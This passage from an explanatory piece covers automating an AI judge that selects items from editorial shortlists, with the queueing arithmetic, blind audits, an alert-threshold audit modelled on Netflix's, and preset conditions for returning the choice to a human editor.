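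The next step is to automate the easy cases. A case may be easy because little depends on it, like the description of a kettle that 40 people look at, or because the judge seems sure. The judge's confidence should be tested separately, since even unanimous votes failed to predict winners in Dooskin's web-page experiments. In the silent comparison, the publisher can look at the 40 shortlists on which the judge's favourite led by most. If the judge and the editor agreed on 30 of those but on only 16 of the other 60, the size of the lead helps show when they will agree, and the judge could take over about six shortlists a day. A strict brief is another sign that a case is suitable for automation, because GPT-5 selected drawings about as well as people did when people gave the instructions. Automation can also be limited to certain occasions, as in Botto, where the taste model picks only the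 last work of a period.

Automating six of the 15 shortlists that arrive each day leaves nine for the editor. An editor who can clear 12 a day would finish each one in a third of a day on average, including time spent waiting in the queue. But the remaining shortlists are the harder ones. If they slow the editor to 11 a day, the average rises to half a day, so automation saves less time than the number of automated cases suggests.

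The next step is ongoing audits. Once a day, the editor chooses from a shortlist without knowing which piece the judge has already picked from it. This choice doesn't delay any other work, so the editor can make it whenever there is time, and it keeps the editor in practice.

Netflix's weekly audit is a useful model for larger pipelines. Kong and colleagues sample about 300 explanations, including ones the system dropped, and have at least three people label each. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The team then has to retune the judge, review the new rubric by hand before release and keep the old one as a fallback. No alert occurred during the five-week test, so this response hasn't been tested in practice. The reviewers still found problems that the scores didn't reflect, such as explanations that passed every criterion but read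 oddly.

The alert rule can set the bar too low for the judge when raters disagree. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the judge has to reach 80%, but if they score 95%, 80% and 65%, it has to reach only 50%, which it could do by guessing. Kong and colleagues widen the range to avoid penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard, but a publisher copying the rule should add a fixed minimum.

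The publisher should write down in advance the conditions for returning the choice to a person. One condition could be that readers prefer the editor's pick in at least 26 of 40 audits where it differs from the automated pick. If the picks were equally good, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The pipeline should go back to silent comparison whenever the judge, writing model, prompt, audience or kind of story changes. A single serious published error should stop automatic release immediately.

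Returning the choice to an editor also requires the editor to have spare hours. If all 15 daily shortlists go back to an editor who can clear 12 a day, the backlog again grows by three a day, so the publisher should decide beforehand which runs to cancel.
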